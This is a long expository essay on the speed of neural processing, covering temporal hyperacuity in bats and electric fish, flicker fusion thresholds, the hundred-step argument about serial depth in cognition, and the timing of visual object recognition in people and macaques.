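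When the simulated cells fired over 10 milliseconds instead of one, adding more of them barely helped, because spikes must overlap to add up to a sharp peak. Spread-out inputs also add up poorly in receiving neurons, whose charge leaks away between inputs. How a bat's brain might use the precise timing of the field potential is still unknown.

One recording from the study shows how precise a slow response can be. The experimenters played a call and then an artificial echo 28 milliseconds later. The midbrain responded 7.8 milliseconds after the call, with a variation of 0.075 milliseconds, and again at 35.8 milliseconds. Subtracting one response time from the other gave an echo delay of 27.99 milliseconds. The lag between each sound and its response was about 100 times as long as the variation, but it was nearly the same for both sounds, so the subtraction cancelled it out.

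Fine timing makes a brain harder to simulate. A program that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, like the fastest simulation of cortex described earlier, can't represent a 10-microsecond difference in when a sound reaches each ear unless it stores spike times more precisely than its step size. A machine built only to locate sounds would not have this problem, since it could compare the signals from two microphones directly.

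### Electric fish

Weakly electric fish produce an electric field and sense changes in it through their skin. Carr, Heiligenberg and Rose (1986), in *A time-comparison circuit in the electric fish midbrain. I. Behavior and physiology*, found that one of these fish, *Eigenmannia*, detects timing differences as small as 400 nanoseconds between signals from different parts of its body. This is a few ten-thousandths of the duration of a spike.

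The fish has a chain of neurons devoted to timing. These neurons are connected electrically, which avoids the jitter that chemical synapses add by releasing transmitter at a slightly different moment each time. Luo and colleagues cite recordings in which single cells further along the fish's pathway respond to differences of 1 microsecond, so individual cells already have much of the precision.

### The bats and the ten nanoseconds

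The most extreme claim is about big brown bats. In 1990, James Simmons and colleagues reported that the bats could detect a change of about 10 nanoseconds in the delay of an echo, equivalent to moving the target by 1.7 micrometres.

The bats sat on a Y-shaped platform and called towards two microphones. Electronics delayed the calls and played them back from loudspeakers as echoes. The echo's delay alternated from one call to the next on one side and stayed constant on the other. The bats got food for choosing the side where the delay changed, and the experimenters made the change smaller until the bats could no longer detect it.

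Beedholm and Møhl, in *Bat sonar* (1998), suspected that the equipment did more than delay the echoes. In the published calibration data, they found that two echoes meant to differ only in delay also differed slightly in shape. The cables that produced the shortest delays appeared to carry signals faster than light, which suggested that something else was affecting the measurements. They proposed that an electrical mismatch at the ends of the cables sent weak reflections back and forth. Longer cables would distort the sound more, so a bat listening for the distortion would produce the same gradual threshold as a bat listening for delay. When they passed artificial calls through badly matched cable and slowed them down for a human listener, the person noticed a difference at about 2 metres of cable, which produces a 10-nanosecond delay.

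Simmons, Ferragamo and Sanderson replied in *Echo delay versus spectral cues for temporal hyperacuity* (2003). They produced the same total delays with different combinations of digital equipment and cable. If the bats had been using a distortion from the cables, their performance should have depended on the cable part of the delay, but it depended on the total. Direct measurements also showed no reflections. They added that 10 nanoseconds was never meant as the bats' everyday acuity, which they put at about 1 microsecond.

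This answers the cable objection fairly well, though both the original result and its defence come from Simmons and his colleagues. The table gives another reason for doubt. Averaging the response times of cells with 100 microseconds of jitter could time an event to 10 nanoseconds only if 100 million of them had fully independent errors, which is almost certainly more than a bat's hearing system contains. If the result is right, the bat must use some other mechanism. Simmons and colleagues accept that current physiology can't explain the result, and they think the physiology needs more study.

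Two later experiments with other bat species are less favourable to the claim, though neither repeated the original test. To detect a 10-nanosecond change, a bat must use the phase of an echo, the exact position of the sound wave's peaks and troughs. *Phase sensitivity in bat sonar revisited* (2008) scrambled the phase, which lengthened the echoes without changing their mix of frequencies, and found bats much less sensitive to this than the earlier results suggested. *Sonar detection of jittering real targets in a free-flying bat* (2010) trained three bats to distinguish a vibrating loudspeaker membrane from a still one. The bats needed movement equivalent to 20 to 75 microseconds of echo delay. However, a flying bat moves its head between calls, which probably hides much of the precision of its hearing.

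Thresholds of half a microsecond or less are better supported, because other researchers have found them too. By the averaging formula, reaching them would take about 40,000 independent cells.

### Flicker fusion

A flashing light looks steady if it flashes fast enough. The lowest frequency at which it looks steady is called the critical flicker fusion frequency. Researchers measure it by asking people what they see, by training animals to choose between flickering and steady lights, or by recording the electrical response of the retina.

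In *The speed of sight*, Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) measured the flicker fusion thresholds of 88 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. The thresholds ranged from 34 to 61 Hz, with a mean of about 50. Forty-nine of the adults took the test three times, and about 80 per cent of the variation in the results came from lasting differences between people. This range is about as wide as the differences between closely related species that live in different light or hunt different prey.

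The range across animal species is far wider. *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* collected measurements for 81 species, from 6.7 Hz for the cane toad to 400 Hz for the black fire beetle. A later review, *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, reports 0.57 Hz for a snail. Some insects, birds and fish exceed 100 Hz, so a fluorescent lamp on a 50 Hz electricity supply, which flickers 100 times a second, may not look steady to them.

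Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared 34 species of vertebrate. They expected small animals with fast metabolisms to have high thresholds, because such animals can turn and react quickly enough to use the information, while a large animal would pay for fast vision without being able to act on it. The data supported this, but the size of the effects varied greatly:

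| Difference between species | Difference in threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 kg more body mass | about 2 Hz lower |
| Ten times the metabolic rate per gram | about 13 Hz higher |
| Active in dim light instead of bright light | about 41 Hz lower |

Body mass matters little except among very large animals. In the same data, a 6-gram lizard has a threshold of 70 Hz and a 14-kilogram dog has one of 80 Hz. Light matters most, because an eye in dim light has to collect light for longer, which blurs quick changes. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* used a model based on these results to predict thresholds of 95 to 97 Hz for three small songbirds, about twice the human average.

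### What the threshold measures

The eye responds to light continuously rather than in separate frames, so flicker fusion, the point at which a flickering light starts to look steady, is not the brain's frame rate. Each response takes time to fade, and rapid changes blur together. If an eye smooths its input with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a light flickering at 10 Hz keeps about 85 per cent of its variation, a 50 Hz light about 30 per cent, and a 100 Hz light about 16 per cent. The flicker weakens gradually as the frequency rises, and the point at which it becomes too weak to notice depends on the brightness of the light and the sensitivity of the viewer.

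Haarlem and colleagues say the threshold for seeing flicker depends on the colour and size of the light, its distance, the part of the retina it falls on, and the viewer's age and physical exhaustion, among other things. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* mentions reports of people seeing flicker at 500 Hz, which some researchers explain by quick eye movements that spread successive flashes across the retina.

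Most of the animal figures describe only the eye. Of the 93 measurements behind the 81-species comparison, 74 recorded the retina's electrical response. Later stages of vision may lose some of the detail the retina picks up, so the animal may notice less than the recording shows. An animal can also have fast eyes without a faster nervous system throughout. Healy and colleagues describe how swordfish raise their flicker threshold by warming the tissue around their eyes.

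### Whether fast-eyed animals experience time as slower

People sometimes infer that a fly or a small bird sees the world in slow motion. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* includes a slowed-down film of two flies chasing each other, meant to show how they might look to a flycatcher. Healy and colleagues say that temporal resolution is directly linked to how people perceive the passage of time, especially when they follow fast movement.

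Perceiving events in finer detail is different from experiencing them as lasting longer. An animal with a threshold of 100 Hz can distinguish more events in a second than one with a threshold of 50 Hz, so its seconds would feel longer if felt duration depended on the number of distinguishable events. But a film shot at 60 frames a second looks smoother than one shot at 24, and both last just as long. The first film looks slow only if someone plays its frames back at 24 a second, and there is no reason to think that a bird's brain does something similar.

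The claim also has odd consequences for people. If felt time were proportional to the flicker threshold, the person whose threshold was 61 Hz in the study by Haarlem and colleagues would experience each second as 1.8 times as long as the person whose threshold was 34 Hz. Time would also seem to slow down whenever someone turned up the lights, since brighter light raises the threshold. *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception* reports that felt time varies with emotion, attention and the task. It also reports the recent view that the brain has no single clock, and that different regions time short and long intervals. The speed of the retina is unlikely to determine how all of them keep time.

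Training an animal to judge durations would not show how it experiences time. A bird that learns to peck ten seconds after a signal has matched its internal state to ten seconds of outside time, and it could do so however long those seconds feel. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that animals with faster vision can follow fast movement better. Healy and colleagues mention a tiger beetle that has to stop repeatedly while chasing prey because its vision is too slow to track the target as the beetle runs.

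### Why neither figure counts steps

Nervous systems can detect time differences much shorter than the time they take to process a signal. Each stage in these pathways takes a large part of a millisecond or more, and the bat's midbrain responded nearly 8 milliseconds after the call. A stage that needed the bat's result before it could begin would have to wait that long. Treating the smallest detectable difference as the length of a mental step would therefore overestimate the speed of thought, giving 100,000 steps a second for a person and 2.5 million for an electric fish.

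The flicker threshold is closer to a measure of throughput than of latency. In the earlier visual example, a signal takes about 150 milliseconds to pass through ten stages, while a person can distinguish about 50 flashes a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. Seven or eight flashes can therefore be at different stages of the visual system at once. But if the right response to the second flash depends on recognising the first, the person has to wait for the first to pass through all ten stages.

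## The hundred-step argument

A neuron usually needs about 10 milliseconds to gather its inputs, fire and pass the spike on, and a person can name a picture in about half a second, which leaves time for only about fifty such steps in a row. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this kind of calculation to argue that any method the brain uses for a quick mental act can have no more than about a hundred steps in a row.

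### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. A neuron needs several milliseconds to react to its inputs and affect the next neuron.
2. People perform many complicated mental acts in less than a second.
3. A step that depends on another step's result cannot begin until that result arrives.

If an act takes time T and each step takes at least t, its serial depth D is at most T ÷ t. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) gives two examples of acts that take about half a second, naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun. An essay in *Nautilus* describes a tennis professional who tracks a serve, moves into position and returns the ball within a few hundred milliseconds.

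If we also assume that these acts involve far more than a hundred operations in total, we can conclude that the brain must do most of the work in parallel. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were still less general than people. That is weak evidence for this assumption, because an inefficient program can take many more steps than the task requires. The size of the input is better evidence. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and a serial machine that read each fibre once, at 10 milliseconds per fibre, would need nearly three hours to process a single glance from one eye.

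### From Feldman to Rumelhart

Feldman and Ballard's paper helped give connectionism its name. Connectionists explain thought with networks of simple units that store knowledge in the strengths of their connections. Their main rivals modelled the mind as a computer program that manipulates symbols according to rules.

Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, cited the small number of sequential steps as an argument against those rivals. He doubted any model that relied on central control, data structures or symbol manipulation, because he saw no obvious way to build one out of neurons.

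Two years later, Feldman (1986) argued more specifically against the idea that the brain works like an interpreter, a program that reads stored instructions and carries them out one at a time while most of the computer's hardware sits idle as memory. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, he estimated that human reactions take only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch, so an interpreter made of neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude. He inferred that the brain must store knowledge directly in its wiring.

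His example, adapted from a model by Lokendra Shastri, is a network that retrieves the taste of ham so that someone can choose a wine. The units for "ham" and "has taste" become active together. Each fact in the network has its own intermediate unit, which fires only if two of its three inputs are active. In this case, only the unit linking ham, taste and salty fires. It activates "salty", and a small network then passes on the answer. The path from question to answer is only a few units long, however many foods the network covers. A serial program that checked its facts one by one would take longer with every fact added, although real programs use indexes to avoid most of that search.

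In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart used the argument against the serial computer as a metaphor for the mind. Many psychologists thought they could study the mind's program without knowing about its hardware, just as a programmer need not know whether a computer contains tubes or transistors. Rumelhart replied that this works for computers only because they all have much the same design, and that different hardware makes different methods easy. He held theories of perception, memory retrieval, speech and sentence comprehension to the limit Feldman had called the "100-step program". One could build a serial computer out of neuron-like units, he wrote, but it would exceed that limit on all but the simplest tasks.

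### How far "a hundred" depends on the step time

The estimates of about a hundred steps were based on different figures. Feldman and colleagues divided a few hundred milliseconds by a few milliseconds. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who criticised the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), gave neurons tens of milliseconds to fire and the tasks up to a second. Rumelhart also arrived at about a hundred, but he put neurons on a scale of milliseconds and most of the processes at about a second, which allows closer to a thousand steps.

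| Length of the mental act | Steps of 1 ms | Steps of 10 ms | Steps of 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 second | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 60,000 | 6,000 | 600 |

Each step in recognising something must take less than 100 milliseconds but can't take much less than 1 millisecond. A half-second act therefore allows tens to hundreds of steps, and fewer for the thinking itself, because the eye and the muscles take up part of the time.

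The uncertainty in the step limit would matter if a rival theory needed 300 steps, but it matters much less against programs that need millions. It also matters less for slower thought, because more steps fit into a longer time and the limit soon rules out little.

### What a shallow network can do

Computer scientists have studied how much can be computed in a small number of steps. They use threshold units, which are simplified neurons that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and switch on if the total reaches a threshold. They measure the number of steps by depth, the number of layers a signal passes through.

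Suppose a network has to determine whether an odd number of its inputs are on. The first layer has as many units as there are inputs, with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every unit receives every input. If five inputs are on, the first five units fire. An output unit adds the signals from the odd-numbered units and subtracts those from the even-numbered ones. Five active inputs give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1, which is 1, and four give 0. For 1,000 inputs this takes 1,001 units and two steps, whereas checking the inputs one at a time would take 1,000 steps.

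Arithmetic needs only slightly more depth. Siu and Bruck showed in *Neural computation of arithmetic functions* that threshold networks can multiply two numbers in four layers and sort a list in five. Siu and Roychowdhury (1992) reduced multiplication to three layers in *Optimal Depth Neural Networks for Multiplication and Related Problems* and proved that networks of reasonable size cannot do it in fewer.

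| Task | Layers of threshold units | Time at 10 ms a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a list of numbers | 2 | 20 ms |
| Multiplying or dividing two numbers | 3 | 30 ms |
| Multiplying a list of numbers together | 4 | 40 ms |
| Sorting a list of numbers | 5 | 50 ms |

The depth stays the same however long the numbers are. The number of units grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the length. If it grew as the cube, for example, doubling the length would multiply the units by eight. Parekh, Phillips and colleagues (2018) regard such networks as a plausible model of parallel computing in constant time, and say the networks can also multiply matrices.

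Sorting shows why methods with few sequential steps need many parallel operations. One quick method compares every pair of numbers at the same time, then counts how many others each number is larger than to find its place in the list. For 1,000 numbers this takes 499,500 comparisons, about fifty times as many as a good serial program, which makes about 10,000 one after another.

These results assume that a unit can take as many inputs as it needs. Neurons come closer to this than logic gates do, since Rumelhart puts the number of inputs per neuron as high as 100,000 in some parts of the brain. Siu and Bruck showed that the number of bits needed for each weight grows with the logarithm of the length of the numbers being processed, so a network can handle long numbers with fairly imprecise weights.

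Other problems seem to need long chains of steps. One example is squaring a number, dividing by a large fixed number, keeping the remainder, and repeating the process on the remainder a thousand times. Each round takes only about ten layers, but it can't start until the previous one has finished. The whole calculation therefore takes about 10,000 layers, or 100 seconds with neurons that need 10 milliseconds per layer. Cryptographers believe that no network of reasonable size can shorten the chain much unless the factors of the fixed number are known. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have relied on it to design puzzles that keep a message locked for a set time, however many processors someone uses.

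A table of ready-made answers avoids a chain of steps, but it soon becomes enormous. A table for every pattern of 37 on-or-off inputs has about 137 billion entries, more than the brain has neurons. Much more modest schemes can also need too many neurons. Feldman considered a visual system with a separate unit for every possible line between two points on the retina. With a million fibres from the eye, there are about half a trillion pairs of points, several times the number of neurons in the brain. Theories of quick perception therefore have to limit the number of neurons as well as the number of successive steps.

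Even if a shallow network could do a task, brains may not contain one. For example, three layers of neurons could in principle multiply two ten-digit numbers in 30 milliseconds, but people need minutes and a piece of paper.

### Whether the limit concerns thought or only its hardware

Fodor and Pylyshyn defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. They classed the hundred-step argument as one of the lures of connectionism. They held that it applied only to how the brain implements thought, and that it ruled out only the absurd idea that brains run their programs the way electronic computers do.

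Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the brain with the VAX, a common computer of the time. Most programs on a VAX were serial, yet electrical activity ran through almost the entire machine at once, so parallel hardware can run a serial program. They added that a process's absolute speed depends on its implementation, so we can't infer from the slowness of neurons how fast a mental program will run unless we know how neurons carry out its operations. Psychologists learn more from relative speeds, such as how much longer people take over one input than another. Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that the Classical view allows a mind to carry out many symbolic operations in parallel.

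The VAX comparison does not remove the limit. A program with a million dependent instructions takes at least about a million cycles, however much of the machine is active during each cycle. At 10 milliseconds a cycle, that is nearly three hours.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, gave an example of a method that the limit excludes. One can add two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding it to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds, but most people answer in less than a second, so they must be using some other method, whatever the hardware is like. The example would still work if the limit were really 1,000 or 10,000 steps.

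Chater and Oaksford accepted that parallel symbolic operations were possible in principle but wanted to see them work. Classical programs typically needed millions of operations. They argued that if anyone knew how to run these programs in a hundred steps, ordinary computers would already be doing it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the limit does not decide between symbols and networks. Multiplying binary numbers is a rule-based operation on symbols, and a threshold network can do it in three layers. The encyclopedia article *TC0*, named after the class of problems that shallow threshold networks can solve, also lists checking whether brackets of several kinds are correctly nested, which is a little like following the clauses of a complicated sentence. A count of steps therefore cannot justify Feldman's doubts about symbol manipulation in general. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that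 it "excludes nothing" seems wrong, because the constraint excludes any method, symbolic or not, that needs a very long chain of neural steps for a quick act.

### Neurons have no clock

Dividing a reaction time by a step time treats neurons as if they took turns, but a cell can fire at any moment, and cells connected in loops influence one another continuously. Feldman and colleagues modelled the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, with a network of 26 units and 138 connections. Units that fit the same orientation excite each other and rival units inhibit each other, until the units for one orientation dominate. A computer simulates this in rounds, but the brain doesn't work in rounds that could be counted.

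The limit holds even if neurons don't work in synchronized rounds, because there is a minimum delay between one cell's spike and the next cell's response. Each link in a causal chain from the eye to the voice adds at least that delay.

The objection does affect which delay to use. Suppose each stage takes 50 milliseconds to finish responding but sends a usable signal to the next stage after 10. Ten stages then take 140 milliseconds, because each starts while the previous one is still working. Dividing 140 by 50 would wrongly suggest time for fewer than three stages. Networks with feedback can also be fast. In models that treat time as continuous, they can settle on a stored memory within about 10 to 30 milliseconds, because some of their cells are always close to firing. The step time should therefore be the time to the first useful signal, which moves the estimate for a half-second act from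 50 steps towards 500.

### More than one operation per neuron

Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubted that the firing of neurons was the right event to count. Many chemical processes take place in a neuron's dendrites, on a wide range of time scales, and they thought nobody knew which scale to use.

Slow chemistry can't add steps to a quick act because it doesn't finish in time, but faster events inside the dendrites could. Feldman had already allowed for this in 1986, when he wrote that little in the theories he was comparing would change if the basic unit were part of a dendritic tree instead of a whole neuron. If each branch worked as a unit that fed the cell body, a neuron would contribute two steps in a row where the argument counts one, and the number of steps possible in the same time would double.

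Another way to count steps is by the arithmetic needed to imitate a neuron. The earlier estimate of 140 dependent operations per millisecond for a cortical cell gives 70,000 in half a second. That count is probably far too high, but it is still well below the millions of steps that Feldman and his colleagues were arguing against. However, each of these operations does much less than a typical step in a program.

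A limit of 50 to 500 neuron-to-neuron steps seems defensible for a half-second act, or perhaps twice that if dendrites count separately. A digital machine that used the same method would need no more steps than the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of a thousand operations implies one microsecond per step, so the machine would complete 50 steps in 50 microseconds.

To complete a task in as few steps as the brain, digital hardware would need the brain's connectivity as well as its method. Feldman and colleagues identified connectivity as the difficulty in 1987. A neuron could connect to thousands of others, while a signal on an ordinary chip rarely went to more than six places. If each unit connects to six others, a signal needs four stages to reach a thousand units, which a neuron can reach in one.

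## How fast the brain recognises an image

Naming a picture takes about half a second, but much of that time goes to finding the word and moving the mouth. Several laboratories have tried to time recognition alone, and in the fastest cases the brain seems to need only about a tenth of a second, or around ten neural steps. Pictures that are hard to make out take longer.

### Finding the animal

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed volunteers photographs they had never seen, each for 20 milliseconds. The volunteers had to respond with the hand only if the photograph contained an animal. They were right about 94 per cent of the time, and their median response time was 445 milliseconds.

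Because that time includes the hand movement, the experimenters also recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after the flash, the signal at the front of the head began to differ between photographs with and without an animal. They concluded that the visual part of the task takes less than 150 milliseconds.

Photographs of animals may also differ from other photographs in simpler ways, such as contrast, and the brain would respond to those differences even if the viewer weren't looking for animals. Rufin VanRullen and Simon Thorpe tried to rule this out in 2001 by reversing which category was the target. *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements* (Kirchner and Thorpe, 2006) says that simple image differences could explain signals earlier than 150 milliseconds but not all of the later ones. Other researchers still doubted that the 150-millisecond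 signal reflected recognition, arguing that only signals whose timing varies with people's reaction times should count as evidence of it.

In their own experiment, Kirchner and Thorpe measured eye movements instead of brain signals. They flashed two photographs side by side for 20 milliseconds and asked 15 volunteers to look as fast as they could toward the one with an animal in it. The point the volunteers had been staring at vanished 200 milliseconds before the photographs appeared, which makes eye movements start sooner. The volunteers looked to the correct side 90.1 per cent of the time, with a median reaction time of 228 milliseconds.

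Some of the quickest eye movements were guesses that started before the volunteer had seen enough. To find the fastest reliable ones, Kirchner and Thorpe sorted the responses by reaction time into 10-millisecond groups. The earliest group with significantly more correct responses than errors was at 120 milliseconds. Preparing an eye movement takes 20 to 25 milliseconds, which leaves 95 to 100 milliseconds for vision.

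The figure applies to the quickest people on their quickest trials. The volunteers' earliest reliable responses ranged from 120 to 230 milliseconds, and seven of the 15 had none at 150 or below. Kirchner and Thorpe attributed this spread to the decision and the movement, because slower volunteers tended to make fewer errors. Eight volunteers also did a simpler task, looking at a single picture wherever it appeared. Their fastest responses took about 90 milliseconds. Having to choose the animal added only 47.5 milliseconds on average.

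To check whether the volunteers could have been looking at, say, the picture with less contrast, Kirchner and Thorpe measured 13 simple properties of 20 animal photographs and 20 others that they had used repeatedly. Several properties differed between the two groups, but none did after they removed the ten most extreme photographs from each. For the remaining photographs, the median response time was 230 milliseconds and the accuracy was 90.5 per cent, almost the same as before.

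This is good evidence about typical responses but weaker evidence about those at 120 milliseconds. A volunteer who used a crude cue on a few very fast trials and properly recognised the animal on the rest would have much the same median as one who properly recognised it every time. The 13 properties also don't include features such as a patch of fur or the outline of a leg.

Practice does not seem to shorten the process. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that the participants categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers inferred that training cannot shorten some stages of vision.

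### From the eye to the temporal lobe

These stages lie along the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that handles object recognition. Signals travel from the retina through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. They continue through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity indicates which object the animal is looking at. The table gives approximate figures from recordings in macaque monkeys.

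| Stage | Earliest responses after a flash | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| Thalamus | 30 ms | 50 ms |
| V1 | 40 ms | 60 ms |
| V2 | 50 ms | 70 ms |
| V4 | 60 ms | 80 ms |
| IT, back part | 70 ms | 90 ms |
| IT, front part | 80 ms | 100 ms |

The retina is slow because its light-sensitive cells respond through a chain of chemical reactions. After the retina, each visual area starts responding about 10 milliseconds after the one before it.

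Typical cells at the front of a monkey's IT respond at 100 milliseconds, and Kirchner and Thorpe note that human latencies are probably longer. A person who needed only 95 to 100 milliseconds of vision therefore probably did not wait for IT. They suggest that the fastest eye movements used information from no higher than V4, which has connections to the areas that control the eyes. In that case the volunteers may have detected something animal-like at 120 milliseconds without yet knowing whether it was a dog or a bird. Kirchner and Thorpe say that vision is not complete at that point.

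### One spike per stage

An area of the cortex usually contains more than one neural step, because a signal that arrives in one layer normally passes through at least one more cell before it leaves. Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, counts at least ten successive synapses between the retina and the temporal lobe, and cites experiments in which people classified visual patterns in about 100 milliseconds. That leaves about 10 milliseconds for each synapse.

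Maass adds that the cells involved usually fire fewer than 100 spikes a second. In 10 milliseconds, a cell at that rate can send at most about one spike, and a cell firing at 50 Hz sends one only about half the time. A single spike is not enough to determine a firing rate. Maass estimates that sampling the rate takes at least 20 to 30 milliseconds, so ten such stages would need at least 200 to 300 milliseconds. He therefore doubts that fast vision encodes quantities as firing rates.

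The argument is strong against a code in which each cell estimates the firing rates of a few others over time. It does not rule out a code based on the combined firing rate of many cells, which needs far less time. Timing could also carry information, since strongly driven cells tend to fire first. Ten cells that fire once each can do so in about 3.6 million different orders, though jitter would make many of these indistinguishable.

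A stage can also keep working after it sends its first spikes. *The time course of visual processing* describes an experiment in which a second image, called a mask, followed each photograph and interfered with its processing. People detected animals better when the mask came later, up to a delay of about 40 to 60 milliseconds. Longer delays hardly helped. The next stage can therefore start on a rough signal after 10 milliseconds and receive a better one over the following 30 to 50 milliseconds.

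### The feedforward sweep

*The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (Lamme and Roelfsema, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of visual activity. The feedforward sweep is the first wave, which passes quickly from each area to the next. Recurrent processing follows, as cells influence others in the same area and higher areas send signals back to lower ones. It changes what a cell responds to, so its later spikes can carry different information from its first ones.

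Chou Hung and colleagues (2005) tested how much information about an object is present in a monkey's brain at the end of the sweep. They recorded from cells in IT while monkeys looked at pictures of objects, and trained a computer program to identify the object in each picture from the cells' activity. The program did this well using spikes from about 100 cells over as little as 12.5 milliseconds, even when an object changed size or position. Most cells can fire only once or not at all in that time, so a group of cells can evidently identify an object with about one spike each. A theoretical paper on vision, *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, accepts from such results that the brain recognises clear images mainly through a largely feedforward process. The program's success shows that the information is present in IT, but the rest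 of the brain may not read it in the same way or as quickly.

### Hard images take longer

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for images that the brain might fail to recognise with the feedforward sweep alone. They tested people, monkeys and AlexNet, an eight-layer artificial neural network without feedback, on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The network did about as well as the monkeys on 149 of the images, but the monkeys did much better on 266 others.

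The experimenters then recorded from 424 sites in the IT of two monkeys. For each 10-millisecond interval after an image appeared, they trained a simple program to identify the object from the activity during it. The program first became as accurate as the monkeys at a median of 115 milliseconds for the images that were easy for the network and 145 milliseconds for the hard ones.

Cells in IT began to respond to hard and easy images at the same time, so the delay for hard images does not come from a slower arrival there. Equalising simple properties such as brightness and contrast reduced the delay only to about 24 milliseconds. It was still about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys looked at the images without a task, and it also appeared in untrained monkeys.

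Kar and colleagues found evidence against the idea that hard images take longer because IT has to average a weaker signal. IT cells fired about 17 per cent more for hard images at around 150 milliseconds. A program trained on early activity also failed on later activity, so the pattern of activity had changed, which more averaging would not explain.

Kar and colleagues think the signals go round a loop. AlexNet's internal activity predicted about 44 per cent of the predictable variation in IT's early responses but less than 20 per cent of the later variation. Networks with more than 20 layers, and a small network with loops, predicted the later responses better. A loop can act like extra layers because it sends a signal through the same cells again. Kar and colleagues assume that one stage of the ventral stream lasts 10 to 15 milliseconds, so 30 milliseconds is enough for at least two more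 stages.

The researchers did not switch off any of the loops, so they could not tell whether the loops lie inside IT, between IT and V4, or between IT and the front of the brain. A masking test supports the idea that the extra time matters for behaviour. When a scrambled picture followed the image after 67 milliseconds, the monkeys' performance suffered more on hard images than on easy ones, but this difference was gone when the delay was 267 milliseconds.

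### Thirteen milliseconds per picture

In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) argued that people can understand a picture without feedback loops in the brain. In RSVP, or rapid serial visual presentation, pictures follow one another at the same spot with no gap. Volunteers watched six or 12 new photographs, each shown for 13 to 80 milliseconds, and said whether they had seen a particular scene, such as a bear catching fish. Half were told what to look for before the sequence and half only afterwards.

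Both groups did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds per picture. Potter and colleagues cite an estimate that a signal needs at least 50 milliseconds to travel up through several visual areas and back, by which time at least three more pictures would have reached the lower areas. If recognition depended on such loops, performance should have dropped sharply somewhere below 50 milliseconds per picture, but it declined gradually.

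Each picture still needs about a tenth of a second to reach IT, so recognition takes longer than 13 milliseconds. Like the flicker threshold, that figure is closer to a throughput.

Critics objected that photographs make poor masks. A photograph with a wide expanse of sky, for instance, has few edges there to interfere with the picture before it, so parts of that picture may linger in the visual system. They repeated the experiment with 16 volunteers for each of four kinds of mask:

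| Mask | Above chance at 13 ms | Above chance at 27 ms | Above chance at 53 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other photographs | yes | yes | yes |
| Visual noise | yes | yes | yes |
| Coloured squares | no | yes | yes |
| Coloured lines | no | no | yes |

The test with coloured lines found no sign that people could detect meaning at 13 or 27 milliseconds per picture. This weakens the case that the sweep alone is enough for recognition, but it does not show that loops are necessary. As the critics noted, a purely feedforward system might also need to see a picture for more than 27 milliseconds.

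Even Potter's original result leaves room for feedback loops. Feedback to the area immediately below can act within 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, so the 50-millisecond estimate applies only to long loops. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* examined brain activity during very fast picture sequences. When pictures were shown more briefly, the first sweep peaked earlier, but information about the picture's category appeared later. The proposed explanation is that the brain used recurrent activity, which takes extra time, to make up for the poor input.

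### More than one wave

The sweep may be more complex than a single wave. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, recorded from V1, V4 and IT at the same time while two macaques looked at 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. Activity in V4 helped to predict later activity in IT at two separate times. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at about 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 120 milliseconds.

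The early prediction resembled the first layers of an artificial network, which respond to simple features, and the late one resembled the last layers, whose responses are closer to categories. Most researchers average over both periods and treat them as one sweep.

Anthes and colleagues also trained programs to name an image's category from IT activity. Using the best single 10-millisecond interval, a program was right 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Averaging the activity over 100 milliseconds raised this to 24.6 per cent. A program that received 20 successive intervals in order reached 42.5 per cent, while one trained on the same intervals in shuffled order reached 30 per cent. So the order of activity in IT contains information about the category that no single interval does.

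These findings are correlations, as Anthes and colleagues acknowledge. They think recurrent connections are the likely cause, but slower fibres from the eye might also produce a second wave without feedback.

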